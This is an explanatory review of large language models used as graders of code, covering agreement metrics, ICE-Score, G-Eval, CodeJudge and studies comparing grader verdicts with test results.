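# Large language models as graders of code and reasoning, and how well their scores track correct answers

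## What does a language-model grader do, and what is it compared with?

A grader is a large language model that reads a program or a chain of reasoning and marks it. It receives a description of the task, the output to mark and instructions on what to look for, and it returns a score, a verdict or a choice between candidates. It does not run the program, and it usually does not have the right answer. Much of the literature calls this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The practice is recent. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports 42 studies of it in software engineering up to August 2025, the earliest from 2023. In 27 of them, the models marked generated code.

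When a grader marks style or readability, its scores can only be compared with human opinion, but for many tasks correctness can be checked independently.

### Tests, pass rates and final answers

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a Python dictionary (a table of keys and values) and removes every entry whose value is `None`, Python's marker for no value. Here are two candidate solutions.

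```python
def drop_none(d):
    return {k: v for k, v in d.items() if v is not None}
```

```python
def drop_none(d):
    return {k: v for k, v in d.items() if v}
```

The version ending in `if v` is wrong. It keeps an entry only when Python treats the value as true, and Python treats 0 and the empty string as false, just like `None`. Given the stock list `{"apples": 0, "pears": None}`, it removes the apples as well as the pears. The example is slightly edited from *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022), which uses a snippet with the same mistake to show that code can fail its tests and still be close to a solution.

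A test suite is a set of inputs and the results a correct program should give for them. Running both candidates on the stock list exposes the error, but running them on `{"a": 1, "b": None}` does not, because both return the correct result. "Functional correctness" means that a program does what the task asks. In practice, it is nearly always judged by whether the program passes a particular test suite, so a suite with too few tests or with errors will mislabel some programs.

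Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the benchmark that much later work on graders borrows. HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. Its usual statistic is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the estimate is

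$$\text{pass@}k=\mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{problems}}\left[1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right].$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs drawn from the n all fail. With ten programs of which three pass, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 0.53. Subtracting the square of the failure rate from 1 is simpler and gives 0.51, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. At k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n averaged over problems, which is the plain pass rate. Pass@1 is still a standard headline metric five years later. *CodeForge-MA* (2026), on training several cooperating models to write code, uses pass@1 on hidden tests as its primary metric.

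The equivalent check in mathematics takes less work than running tests on code. If the answer to a problem is 42, a simple rule can compare the last line of a model's solution with 42, and the share of solutions that match is the final-answer accuracy. *SWE-RM* (2025), which trains a model to score code changes, likens test feedback to this kind of rule-based check. The comparison is fair, but a program that passes a good test suite mostly does what it should, whereas a chain of reasoning can reach 42 through two errors that cancel.

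### Why anyone wants a grader

A language-model grader is useful because tests take work to write and run. Evtikhiev and Sokolov point out that every new programming language or domain needs its own hand-made test suite, and He and colleagues add that someone must also configure an environment to run the tests. This work is manageable for a single function but often not for a change to a large existing codebase, where each repository needs a software image with every dependency fixed at the right version, a curated test suite and a working test runner. *Dockerless* (2026) calls building these environments "prohibitively expensive" and notes that many real codebases have no usable tests at all. It also reports that frontier coding agents keep much of their ability without such an environment, with the share of issues they resolve falling by 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points. The bottleneck is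 therefore checking the code, since agents can already write it without an environment.

Running unknown code is also risky. Chen and colleagues built a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with its own firewall rules, so that a generated program could not alter the host machine or send data out of it. *ICE-Score* (Zhuo, 2023) asks a language model to score code from 0 to 4, citing both the cost of test suites and the danger of running the code.

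A grader can also be used to choose among many attempts. Codex-S, one of Chen and colleagues' models, wrote at least one passing program for 77.5% of the HumanEval problems when it had 100 tries at each. Someone without the tests has to pick one of the hundred. Picking the program with the highest average probability per token, as assigned by the model, solved 44.5% of the problems. A better way of picking could close some of the gap between 44.5% and 77.5%.

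*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) notes that checking code without running it is lightweight but can be less reliable, and that the result sometimes depends on stylistic patterns instead of what the code does.

### Why text overlap does not do the job

Before language models could grade, researchers without tests compared a program with a reference solution as text. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures how many short runs of tokens in the candidate also occur in the reference, with a penalty for candidates that are too short. CodeBLEU adds some knowledge of programming languages. It is a weighted sum of four parts,

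$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\,\text{BLEU}+\beta\,\text{BLEU}_w+\gamma\,\text{Match}_{ast}+\delta\,\text{Match}_{df},$$

where BLEU_w gives keywords extra weight, Match_ast compares syntax trees, Match_df compares how values flow between variables, and the weights sum to 1.

The problem shows up in the dictionary task if the `is not None` version is the reference. The faulty `if v` version matches it token for token except for three missing words. A four-line loop that uses different variable names, skips the `None` entries and copies the rest is correct, but it shares far less text with the reference. A single reference covers only one of the many ways to write the same function.

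Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for right and wrong programs on four random HumanEval problems and found that the two distributions overlapped heavily, with wrong programs often scoring higher than right ones. Evtikhiev and Sokolov give an example in which a model was asked to join the strings in `['a', 'b', 'c']` and answered `set(['a','b','b'])`. The answer joins nothing and has the wrong letters, but its BLEU score was 48 out of 100. In the same study, six overlap metrics were averaged over a whole dataset of Python one-liners, and none could reliably pick the model that human developers preferred when the scores differed by less than five points.

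*CodeBLEU* (2020), which introduced the newer metric, reports correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 with human scores on three tasks, higher than plain BLEU on each. But it did not compare the metric with test results, and it calculated the correlations across whole systems. *CodeForge-MA* uses CodeBLEU only as a smooth signal of whether training is stable, never to select a model, which seems about right.

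### Forms of grading

In pointwise grading, the model marks one output at a time, on a scale or as correct or incorrect. In pairwise grading, it sees two outputs and picks the better one. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of graders in software engineering, describes a pairwise benchmark called CodeJudgeBench, which pairs a verified good response with a bad one and counts how often each of 26 graders picks the good one. Guessing would be right about half the time. A pairwise choice alone does not show whether either output is correct, because a grader can pick the better of two broken programs. In listwise grading, which He and colleagues also describe, the grader ranks more than two candidates.

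Reference-based grading gives the grader a reference solution, while reference-free grading gives it only the task and the output. Reference-free grading is more useful because new tasks seldom come with a solution, but it is also harder because the grader has to work out what a correct program would do.

### Measures of agreement

Suppose each program i has a score $x_i$ from the grader and a label $y_i$ from the tests, 1 for pass and 0 for fail. The simplest comparison needs a verdict, so somebody first chooses a cut-off and treats every score at or above it as "correct". Then

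$$\text{false acceptance rate}=\frac{\text{wrong programs accepted}}{\text{all wrong programs}},\qquad \text{false rejection rate}=\frac{\text{correct programs rejected}}{\text{all correct programs}}.$$

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) measures both rates for graders that run no tests, and calls them the false positive rate and the false negative rate. The two should be reported separately because a useless grader that accepts everything would still have a false rejection rate of zero.

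Plain accuracy hides that uselessness whenever most programs are correct, and Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It is

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases on which grader and tests agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. As *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* explains, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse. Cohen's version of chance, which *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets out, imagines that both sides keep their own proportions of yes and no but hand them out at random. That gives $p_e = p_A^+p_B^+ + p_A^-p_B^-$, with $p_A^+$ the grader's share of yes verdicts and $p_B^+$ the share of programs that pass. Let 80 of 100 programs pass. A grader that accepts all of them agrees with the tests 80% of the time, $p_e$ is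 also 0.80, and kappa is 0. A grader that accepts 76 of the 80 correct programs and 14 of the 20 wrong ones agrees 82% of the time, chance accounts for 0.74, and kappa is 0.31. Two points of accuracy separate a worthless grader from a weak but real one.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct program scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, an interpretation that *Bayes’ theorem, the ROC diagram and reference values* gives for medical tests:

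$$\text{AUROC}=P(x_{\text{correct}}>x_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac12P(x_{\text{correct}}=x_{\text{wrong}}).$$

Guessing gives 0.5. The measure resembles accuracy in pairwise grading, except that it compares two scores that the grader gave separately.

Many papers on graders report correlation coefficients instead, a habit from translation and summarisation research, where the human ratings have many values. Pearson's r measures how nearly the scores and labels lie on a straight line:

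$$r=\frac{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(x_i-\bar x)^2\sum_i(y_i-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Spearman's ρ is Pearson's r computed on ranks, with tied items sharing their average rank. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the common shortcut formula $1-6\sum d_i^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. This formula is exact only when there are no ties, and pass/fail labels always produce ties when there are more than two programs.

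Kendall's tau works on pairs of programs. A pair is concordant if the program with the higher score also has the higher label, and discordant if the order is reversed. Write C and D for the numbers of each, $T_x$ for pairs that tie only in the score and $T_y$ for pairs that tie only in the label. The variant called tau-b, in the form that Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, give, is

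$$\tau_b=\frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(C+D+T_x)(C+D+T_y)}}.$$

Now let a grader mark ten programs from 0 to 4. The five that pass get 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 and the five that fail get 2, 1, 1, 0, 0. No grader could separate them better. Each of the 25 pairs made of one passing and one failing program is concordant, so C = 25, D = 0 and AUROC is 1. There are 45 pairs in all, though, and the other 20 tie in the label. Six of those tie in the score as well and drop out of the formula. The remaining 14 have different scores and the same label, so $T_y$ = 14, and

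$$\tau_b=\frac{25}{\sqrt{25\times39}}\approx0.80.$$

The missing 0.20 comes from comparing a five-point score with a two-valued label, not from an error by the grader. The grader gave one passing program a 4 and another a 3, while the label marks both as passing. Reducing the scores to accept (3 or 4) and reject removes the effect.

| Measure | Scores from 0 to 4 | Scores reduced to accept/reject |
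|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 1 |
| Pearson's r | 0.91 | 1 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.89 | 1 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 0.80 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | needs a cut-off | 1 |

The verdicts also depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 4 instead of 3, the same scores give a false rejection rate of 40% and a kappa of 0.6.

For pass/fail labels the link between tau-b and AUROC is exact. With $n_+$ passing programs, $n_-$ failing ones and U pairs whose scores differ,

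$$\tau_b=(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{\frac{n_+n_-}{U}}.$$

The square root does not depend on whether the grader ranks correct programs above wrong ones, and it can be small. If only two of 20 programs pass, a grader that gives all 20 different scores and puts the two correct ones on top has a tau-b of 0.44. A tau-b of 0.4 on code may therefore be mediocre or nearly the best possible, depending on the pass rate and the spread of the scores. Coarse scales with many ties are less affected, so comparing the tau-b of a five-point grader with that of a continuous metric puts the continuous metric at a slight disadvantage.

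Deutsch and colleagues, working on translation, object to tau-b for a different reason: it gives no credit for correctly predicting a tie. They prefer to measure the share of all pairs that a metric correctly orders or correctly ties, after a calibration step that treats small score differences as ties. This measure suits careful human ratings, where a tie means equal quality, better than pass/fail labels, since two failing programs can differ greatly in quality, as the `if v` slip shows.

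### Three levels

A correlation also depends on which outputs go into it together. Let $x_{ij}$ be the score of system i's output on problem j and $y_{ij}$ its label, for N systems and M problems, and let c be any of the coefficients above. Gao and colleagues distinguish, among others,

$$\text{within-problem}=\frac1M\sum_{j}c\big((x_{ij})_i,(y_{ij})_i\big),\qquad \text{pooled}=c\big((x_{ij})_{ij},(y_{ij})_{ij}\big),\qquad \text{system-level}=c\big((\bar x_i)_i,(\bar y_i)_i\big).$$

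Within-problem agreement compares answers to the same task, then averages over tasks. It is the relevant measure when a grader has to choose one program out of a hundred for a single task. The answers may all be samples from one model. Pooled agreement combines all answers to all tasks, which matches the use of a single cut-off score for every task. System-level agreement compares each system's average score with its pass rate, as a leaderboard would. A grader can do well on this measure while misjudging many individual answers, because averaging cancels part of the error.

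Gao and colleagues call within-problem and pooled figures "input level" and "global level", while Zhuo calls them "example-level" and "corpus-level". Because Zhuo's corpus-level figures are pooled, they don't directly measure how well a grader ranks systems.

A grader's AUROC can be misleadingly high when it is pooled across tasks. Suppose nine of ten programs pass on an easy task and one of ten passes on a hard task. A grader that gives every program for the easy task a 4 and every program for the hard task a 1 has a pooled AUROC of 0.90. Its scores separate the easy task from the hard one but don't distinguish between programs for the same task, so its AUROC within each task is 0.5.

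A within-problem correlation is undefined if all the programs for a problem pass, all fail, or all get the same score from the grader, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers usually leave such problems out of the average, which can inflate it. Deutsch and colleagues rounded a translation metric's scores into a few coarse buckets, which produced ties on the difficult cases. Those cases dropped out of the average, and the reported correlation rose by a large margin even though the rounding had only removed information. With code, problems drop out unintentionally, because very easy and very hard problems yield uniform pass/fail labels. Two within-problem correlations are therefore comparable only if they cover the same problems.

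## How does ICE-Score turn a program into a number?

ICE-Score consists of a fixed prompt and one call to a language model. The prompt has four parts: a general instruction, a criterion, three evaluation steps, and the material to grade (the task, the program and sometimes a reference solution). The model replies with a whole number from 0 to 4, which is the score. Zhuo also released the method as a small Python package, with a single function that takes the problem, the program, the aspect to grade and the name of a model. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) calls this strategy "Direct Assess", because the model judges correctness outright instead of, for example, writing tests first.

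### The prompt

In the general instruction, Zhuo tells the model that it will see a code snippet for a problem and must rate it on one metric only. The wording would suit a human annotator equally well, and includes a request to "keep this document open while reviewing".

The criterion defines the metric. Zhuo wrote one criterion for usefulness and another for functional correctness. The usefulness scale describes every level and follows the scale developers used to rate code in *Out of the BLEU*, by Evtikhiev and colleagues. The correctness scale describes only its lowest and highest levels.

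| Score | Usefulness | Functional correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | irrelevant to the problem | fails all possible tests |
| 1 | relevant, but starting from scratch is easier | no description |
| 2 | needs large changes, still of some use | no description |
| 3 | needs a slight change | no description |
| 4 | solves the problem | passes all possible tests |

The correctness criterion defines the metric as "execution-based quality" and refers to "all possible unit tests", but ICE-Score runs no code and gives the model no tests. The model has to come up with test cases itself and work out from the program's text what each would return. For the dictionary task in the previous section, that means thinking of an entry with the value 0 and noticing that `if v` drops it. Zhuo also tells the model to assess the logic line by line and to ignore the length of the code. The paper prints one wording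 of this criterion, which mentions reference code twice, although the reference-free variant supplies none.

The correctness scale also doesn't describe the scores between 0 and 4. The `if v` program passes many tests and fails a few, so neither 0 nor 4 fits it. A model that follows the criterion closely will pick a score in between, while the test label is "fail". On a strict reading of the scale, only a 4 counts as "correct".

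The prompt then lists the evaluation steps. The model should identify what the problem requires, compare the snippet with the problem to check that it covers every requirement, and assign the score. These steps are the same for every task and both criteria, except for the name of the metric and a small change when there is a reference solution. In the standard version, the model gives its score without first writing out the steps.

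Zhuo sets the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token, and at 0 it always picks the most probable one. The same prompt should then produce the same score each time, so one call per program is enough.

### What G-Eval does differently

ICE-Score is based on *G-Eval* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which grades summaries and chatbot replies. *G-Eval* uses almost the same general instruction, but it differs from ICE-Score in where the steps come from and how it computes the score.

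G-Eval has the language model write evaluation steps from the instruction and the criterion, then puts those steps into the prompt for every output. ICE-Score supplies fixed steps instead, but they closely resemble the ones that G-Eval's model wrote for judging the coherence of news summaries, with the problem in place of the news article and the code snippet in place of the summary. On a benchmark of summaries, leaving out the generated steps lowered G-Eval's average Spearman correlation with human ratings only slightly, from 0.514 to 0.500.

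The scoring differs more. G-Eval takes an average over the possible scores $s_i$, weighted by the probability that the model gives to each:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i p(s_i)\,s_i.$$

GPT-4 did not expose these probabilities at the time, so Liu and colleagues sampled 20 scores at temperature 1 and used the frequency of each score instead. If twelve samples are 3s and eight are 4s, the G-Eval score is 3.4, whereas ICE-Score would return 3.

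Liu and colleagues used the weighting because one digit often dominates, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, and because models tend to answer in whole numbers even when the prompt requests decimals. Both produce many ties. Zhuo argues that temperature 0 makes the weighting unnecessary. That is right for repeatability, and one call takes less compute than 20, but a single whole number leaves all the ties in place.

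Ties can also make a grader look better than it is. When Liu and colleagues removed the weighting from G-Eval with GPT-4, Kendall's tau rose from 0.418 to 0.446 while Spearman's ρ fell from 0.514 to 0.502. They attribute the rise to how tau handles ties, and they warn against comparing the unweighted figure with other metrics. Zhuo's results on code have the same problem.

### Usefulness ratings on CoNaLa

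Zhuo ran two experiments, both with GPT-3.5-turbo as the main grader. Current models are far stronger than that 2023 model, so the figures below are best read as historical results.

The first experiment used CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks from the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. Five models had each written a snippet for every task, and on average about 4.5 experienced developers had rated each snippet's usefulness from 0 to 4. ICE-Score used nearly the same scale, which should help its scores agree with the developers' ratings.

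ICE-Score's main competitor was *CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023), which uses a model pretrained on code to turn each token of the candidate program and of a reference solution into a vector. It matches each token with the most similar token in the other program and combines the similarities into precision and recall. The F1 version weights the two equally, and the F3 version gives recall more weight. Unlike BLEU, CodeBERTScore can match differently named variables that play the same role, but it requires a reference solution.

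Without a reference solution in the prompt, ICE-Score had a Kendall's tau of 0.556 within problems and 0.546 pooled. The best results from older metrics were 0.505 and 0.464, both from versions of CodeBERTScore. ICE-Score's lead in Pearson's r within problems was only 0.613 to 0.609. Adding the reference solution made almost no difference (tau was 0.554 within problems). Zhuo suggests the references were imperfect, since human raters gave them an average of 3.4 out of 4.

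The paper has two slips. Zhuo's text reports 0.556 and 0.546 as Spearman correlations, but the results table lists them as Kendall's tau; Spearman's ρ was 0.594 and 0.635. The text also counts 2,860 snippets from 5 models and 472 tasks, but 5 × 472 is 2,360. Zhou and colleagues had already printed the same wrong product, so Zhuo seems to have taken it from them along with the experimental design.

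ICE-Score lost its lead over CodeBERTScore when Tong and Zhang (2024), in *CodeJudge*, reran it on CoNaLa with GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106, a version from November 2023. For most of the older metrics, their correlations are within 0.003 of Zhuo's within-problem figures, so the set-up must have been nearly identical. But ICE-Score's tau without a reference was 0.462, below the 0.499 of the F1 version of CodeBERTScore. With a reference, it dropped to 0.253. Tong and Zhang suspect that the grader gave too much weight to superficial differences from the reference. With the open model Llama-3-70B as grader, tau without a reference rose to 0.603.

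Ghoummaid, Tchuiev and colleagues (2025), in *MATCH*, reran ICE-Score with GPT-4o and also found that it did worse than CodeBERTScore on CoNaLa, with a Spearman correlation of 0.561 against 0.662. The same prompt can thus do better or worse than CodeBERTScore depending on the model used, so identifying an ICE-Score grader requires the model's name and version.

### Test results on HumanEval

The second experiment is more directly about correctness. Zhuo used the HumanEval problems in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript, with programs by code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's Codex. Each program had a pass or fail label. The problems had nearly 200 programs each on average, too many to grade at reasonable cost, so Zhuo drew 20 at random for each. Because all the programs came from a single model, the experiment cannot show how well ICE-Score ranks systems.

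The table gives averages over the four languages. METEOR is an overlap metric from machine translation that matches single words and partly accounts for their order.

| Metric | Tau, within problems | Spearman, within problems | Tau, pooled | Spearman, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE-Score, no reference | 0.336 | 0.343 | 0.313 | 0.322 |
| ICE-Score with reference | 0.330 | 0.340 | 0.409 | 0.431 |
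| METEOR | 0.251 | 0.298 | 0.309 | 0.379 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.253 | 0.299 | 0.281 | 0.343 |
| CodeBERTScore (F3) | 0.243 | 0.291 | 0.275 | 0.336 |

Within problems, ICE-Score is ahead on both coefficients. In the pooled columns, the reference-free version is slightly higher than METEOR on tau but clearly lower on Spearman. In Python it is lower on both, with a tau of 0.294 against METEOR's 0.349.

Why do the two coefficients disagree? Zhuo computed them with the default settings of the scipy library, which for Kendall means tau-b. Suppose that a share p of the programs passes and that a metric produces no ties. In a large sample,

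$$\tau_b\approx(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{2p(1-p)},\qquad \rho\approx(2\,\text{AUROC}-1)\sqrt{3p(1-p)},$$

so ρ is about 1.22 times tau whatever the quality of the metric. METEOR's pooled figures fit this, with a ratio of 1.23. For a score that takes only two values, ρ and tau are equal. ICE-Score's ratio is 1.03. Most of GPT-3.5's scores must therefore have fallen on one or two of the five available values, and its marks carried little more information than a yes or a no.

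For a fixed set of labels, AUROC depends on ρ multiplied by the spread of the ranks, and ICE-Score's ties narrow that spread. METEOR, a word-matching metric from 2005, has a higher pooled ρ in Java, Python and JavaScript and a practically equal one in C++ (0.319 against 0.321). So in all four languages, across the pooled programs, METEOR ranked a passing program above a failing one more often than reference-free ICE-Score did. However, METEOR used a reference solution, and ICE-Score did not.

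With a reference, ICE-Score moves ahead in the pooled columns, by 0.100 on tau and 0.052 on Spearman. The larger lead on tau is again partly due to ties. The reference improves the pooled figures a lot but the within-problem figures not at all, possibly because it makes scores more comparable across tasks, so that a 3 on a hard task means roughly the same as a 3 on an easy one. That would improve pooled agreement without helping the grader choose between two programs for the same task.

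The within-problem lead should be read with caution as well, because the averages for ICE-Score and METEOR may cover different sets of problems. A problem drops out of a metric's average when all its programs get the same score, and this happens more often with a grader that uses one or two values than with a continuous metric. These figures are also not comparable with those of Zhou and colleagues, who leave tied pairs out of the denominator of tau. They report 0.558 for METEOR on Java, while Zhuo's within-problem value is 0.358.

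GPT-3.5 may also have seen some of the material in training. Zhuo considers this likely for the CoNaLa tasks and the Python version of HumanEval, both public since 2021 or earlier, and unlikely for the human ratings and the generated programs. Familiarity with the tasks doesn't seem to have helped the grader here, though a remembered solution could serve as well as a reference. Python had the lowest reference-free tau of the four languages, both within problems and pooled. It also had the lowest correlation when Ghoummaid and colleagues used GPT-4o, with a Spearman correlation of 0.310 against 0.504 for Java, although their figures are averages over test splits and not directly comparable with Zhuo's.

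Researchers have nevertheless used ICE-Score as a stand-in for tests. *GenSIaC* (2025), a study of models that write configuration scripts for servers and networks, cites ICE-Score's success against CodeBERTScore and uses GPT-4 with Zhuo's prompt to score functional correctness. It then rescales the scores to between 0 and 1, to match the range of a pass rate. The rescaled average is still not a pass rate, because if ten scripts all score 3, the average is 0.75, even though by the prompt's wording none of them passes every test.

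### Written reasoning and a stronger model

Zhuo tested two changes to the method but, citing limited resources, only on CoNaLa. The first adds the words "Step-by-step Evaluation:" to the end of the prompt, so that the model writes out its reasoning before the score. The second replaces GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Kendall's tau changed as follows:

| Version | No reference, within problems | No reference, pooled | With reference, within problems | With reference, pooled |
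|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.554 | 0.539 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 0.561 | 0.579 | 0.571 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4 | 0.612 | 0.592 | 0.592 | 0.632 |

Using the stronger model, GPT-4, helped more than adding written reasoning in every column. Written reasoning helped mostly in the pooled columns and barely changed the reference-free figure within problems. Zhuo did not test GPT-4 with written reasoning.

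Both changes improved agreement with developers' opinions of how useful a snippet is. These experiments don't show whether the changes also improve agreement with tests. A developer may rate the `if v` program a 3 because the fix is three words long, and a grader that also gives it a 3 will agree with the developer but disagree with the tests.

When the model writes out its reasoning, a parser has to find the score in the text. Zhuo's parser looks for numbers in sentences that contain the word "score" or the name of the metric, and takes the most frequent one if it finds several. If it finds none, it records a 0 when the reply contains "N/A" and a 1 otherwise. The printed code recognises a number only if it stands alone between spaces, though it allows endings such as a full stop or "/4". A reply like "I give it a score of 3, because the logic is sound" therefore yields no number, because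 a comma follows the 3, and the graded program gets a 1. Zhuo admits that the rules may not be optimal. Such a parsing failure looks the same as a low mark from the model, so anyone using this kind of grader should count the failures separately.

### CodeJudge: analysis first, verdict second

Tong and Zhang suspected that ICE-Score was weak because it has the model give a score outright. Their example is a HumanEval task to sort the letters within each word of a sentence while keeping the words in order. One candidate sorts the letters but doesn't join them back into words, so it crashes on every input. Another contains only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. ICE-Score gave both a 2 when it had no reference. With a reference, it gave the crashing candidate a 3, the same mark as a correct program written differently. This is one example, chosen by researchers presenting a rival method,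 but it is consistent with a grader whose marks barely differ between programs.

Tong and Zhang's alternative, CodeJudge, comes in two versions. The version for yes/no verdicts calls the model twice. In the first call, the model identifies the required functions, examines the program's logic and writes a report on anything missing. The prompt forbids it to provide a corrected program. In the second call, the model receives the report and answers "Yes" if the report finds the program correct and "No" otherwise. Tong and Zhang describe this second call as a double-check, but the prompt they print contains only the report. Without the task or the program, the model can turn the analysis into a verdict but can't tell if the analysis is wrong.

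The other version produces a graded score. The model gets a catalogue of common faults, each with a severity, and lists the ones it finds. Missing imports and inefficient code are negligible, an unhandled edge case is small, a logic error is major, and undefined names or unfinished code are fatal. The program starts with 100 points and loses 5, 50 or 100 for each small, major or fatal fault. The formula in the paper has a sign error that would push the score of faulty programs above 1. The intended calculation must be

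$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{5\,n_{\text{small}}+50\,n_{\text{major}}+100\,n_{\text{fatal}}}{100}\right),$$

where each n is the number of faults of that severity. Tong and Zhang chose the penalties by trying several settings on 32 HumanEval tasks.

A score built this way improves on a bare 3 because it comes with reasons, but it depends heavily on how the model classifies a fault. The `if v` slip could fairly be called an unhandled edge case, which gives 0.95, or a logic error, which gives 0.50. Tong and Zhang used this version only on CoNaLa, where they compared its scores with usefulness ratings, and used the two-call version wherever they had tests.

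Those comparisons also include a very simple baseline, a prompt that asks the model to determine whether the code is correct and to output Yes or No. The table shows Kendall's tau between the scores and test results, with GPT-3.5 as the grader. HumanEval-X is a version of HumanEval in several programming languages, five of which are used here. The APPS problems are 100 competition problems, and BigCodeBench has practical tasks that involve many library calls.

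| Method | HumanEval-X, no reference | HumanEval-X, with reference | APPS, no reference | APPS, with reference | BigCodeBench, no reference | BigCodeBench, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain yes/no question | 0.390 | 0.570 | −0.058 | 0.103 | 0.131 | 0.251 |
| ICE-Score | 0.349 | 0.475 | 0.140 | 0.224 | 0.117 | 0.321 |
| CodeJudge | 0.502 | 0.612 | 0.153 | 0.354 | 0.317 | 0.392 |

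CodeJudge scores highest in every column. More surprisingly, the plain question did better than ICE-Score on HumanEval-X, with and without a reference. Ties don't explain this, since ICE-Score's Spearman correlations there (0.363 and 0.492) are also lower than the plain question's. ICE-Score mostly did better than the plain question on the harder problems, so its criterion and steps may help there, but all three methods are weak on APPS without a reference.

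Tong and Zhang also report accuracy, counting an ICE-Score of 4 as "correct" and anything lower as "incorrect". Without a reference, CodeJudge was right on 73.1% of the HumanEval-X programs and ICE-Score on 62.5%. On BigCodeBench, CodeJudge was right on 54.6% and ICE-Score on 46.5%, while random guessing would get about 50%. ICE-Score's tau on BigCodeBench was slightly positive, so the cut-off must be part of the reason for its low accuracy there.

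A stronger grader reduced the advantage of the two-call design. With Llama-3-70B and no reference, the average tau over the five languages of HumanEval-X was 0.619 for CodeJudge, 0.574 for the plain question and 0.502 for ICE-Score. CodeJudge's lead over the plain question was 0.045, compared with 0.112 when GPT-3.5 was the grader. The lead may not hold with models from 2026.

When Tong and Zhang added step-by-step prompting to CodeJudge's analysis, its accuracy on HumanEval-X fell from 81.6% to 78.6% with a reference and from 74.4% to 72.2% without one. They saw the model give a verdict in its first sentence and then support it with false evidence. In one case, it labeled a correct function incomplete and wrote that the function ignored how often a number occurs, although the code checks this. In another, the function contained only `pass`. The model wrote that the code was missing, produced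 a full solution, and then graded that solution instead, concluding that the requirements were met. Zhuo had found that step-by-step prompting helped ICE-Score on CoNaLa, but ICE-Score had no written analysis before the prompting was added, whereas CodeJudge did.

Tong and Zhang also went through 600 of CodeJudge's wrong verdicts by hand, many of them on APPS. In 53% the model had misread the logic of the code, for instance by describing behaviour the program didn't have. In 26% it had misunderstood what the task required. In the remaining 21% it had complained about error handling, such as a missing check for invalid input, in programs that often didn't need it.

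## How often does a grader recognise correct code by reading it?

Tong and Zhang asked their graders to answer yes or no to whether each program was correct, and compared the answers with test results. Later studies do the same with more graders, harder programs and newer models. Their results range from no better than guessing to about 95% accuracy, depending on the grader and the programs.

### Functions from real projects

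Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models grade 1,405 Java and 1,281 Python functions. The tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark built from real software projects. Human developers wrote 374 of the functions, and the same eight models wrote the rest. Each grader saw the task description, the function's signature and the code, but no reference solution, and had to judge the code correct or wrong. Crupi and colleagues compared these verdicts with test results, after removing tasks with faulty tests.

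GPT-4-turbo was the best grader overall, with a kappa of 0.21 in Java and 0.10 in Python. In Java it accepted 72% of the functions that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed. A grader that guessed would accept both groups equally often, so the 22-point gap comes from reading the code. For a yes/no verdict, AUROC is 0.5 plus half of this gap, which gives 0.61. In Python it accepted 46% of the functions that passed and 35% of those that failed, for an AUROC of about 0.56.

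Most of the smaller models barely distinguished correct code from wrong code. DeepSeek Coder 1.3B accepted 82% of the correct Java functions and 79% of the wrong ones. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave no usable verdict for 22% of the Python functions.

The prompt mattered less than the model. The figures above come from the best of four prompts, which has the model reason step by step before it answers. With the analysis prompt from CodeJudge, GPT-4-turbo's kappa was 0.15 in Java and 0.11 in Python, so that prompt did not show the advantage that Tong and Zhang had found. Many CoderEval functions call project code that the grader can't see, but this doesn't explain the weak results, because the findings were the same for the 80 Java and 58 Python tasks without outside dependencies.

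Crupi and colleagues read 15 false acceptances and 15 false rejections for each model to find out what went wrong. In 37% of the false acceptances, the grader missed a bug, such as a missing check for null values that the description explicitly asked for. In 32% it didn't know that the task needed particular objects from the surrounding project, and in 27% the description was ambiguous. In 33% of the false rejections, the grader criticised statements that weren't in the function or claimed that something was missing when it was there, and in 19% it misunderstood the code. Less often, it rejected a function for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as inefficiency.

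Crupi and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to test whether correct verdicts came from understanding the code. They took 332 functions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-turbo had both correctly accepted and made two variants of each. In one variant, an automatic tool inserted a small bug. In the other, the researchers changed the code without changing its behaviour, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop. Both graders rejected at least 88% of the buggy variants, but GPT-4-turbo also rejected 21% of the bug-free variants in Java and 36% in Python.

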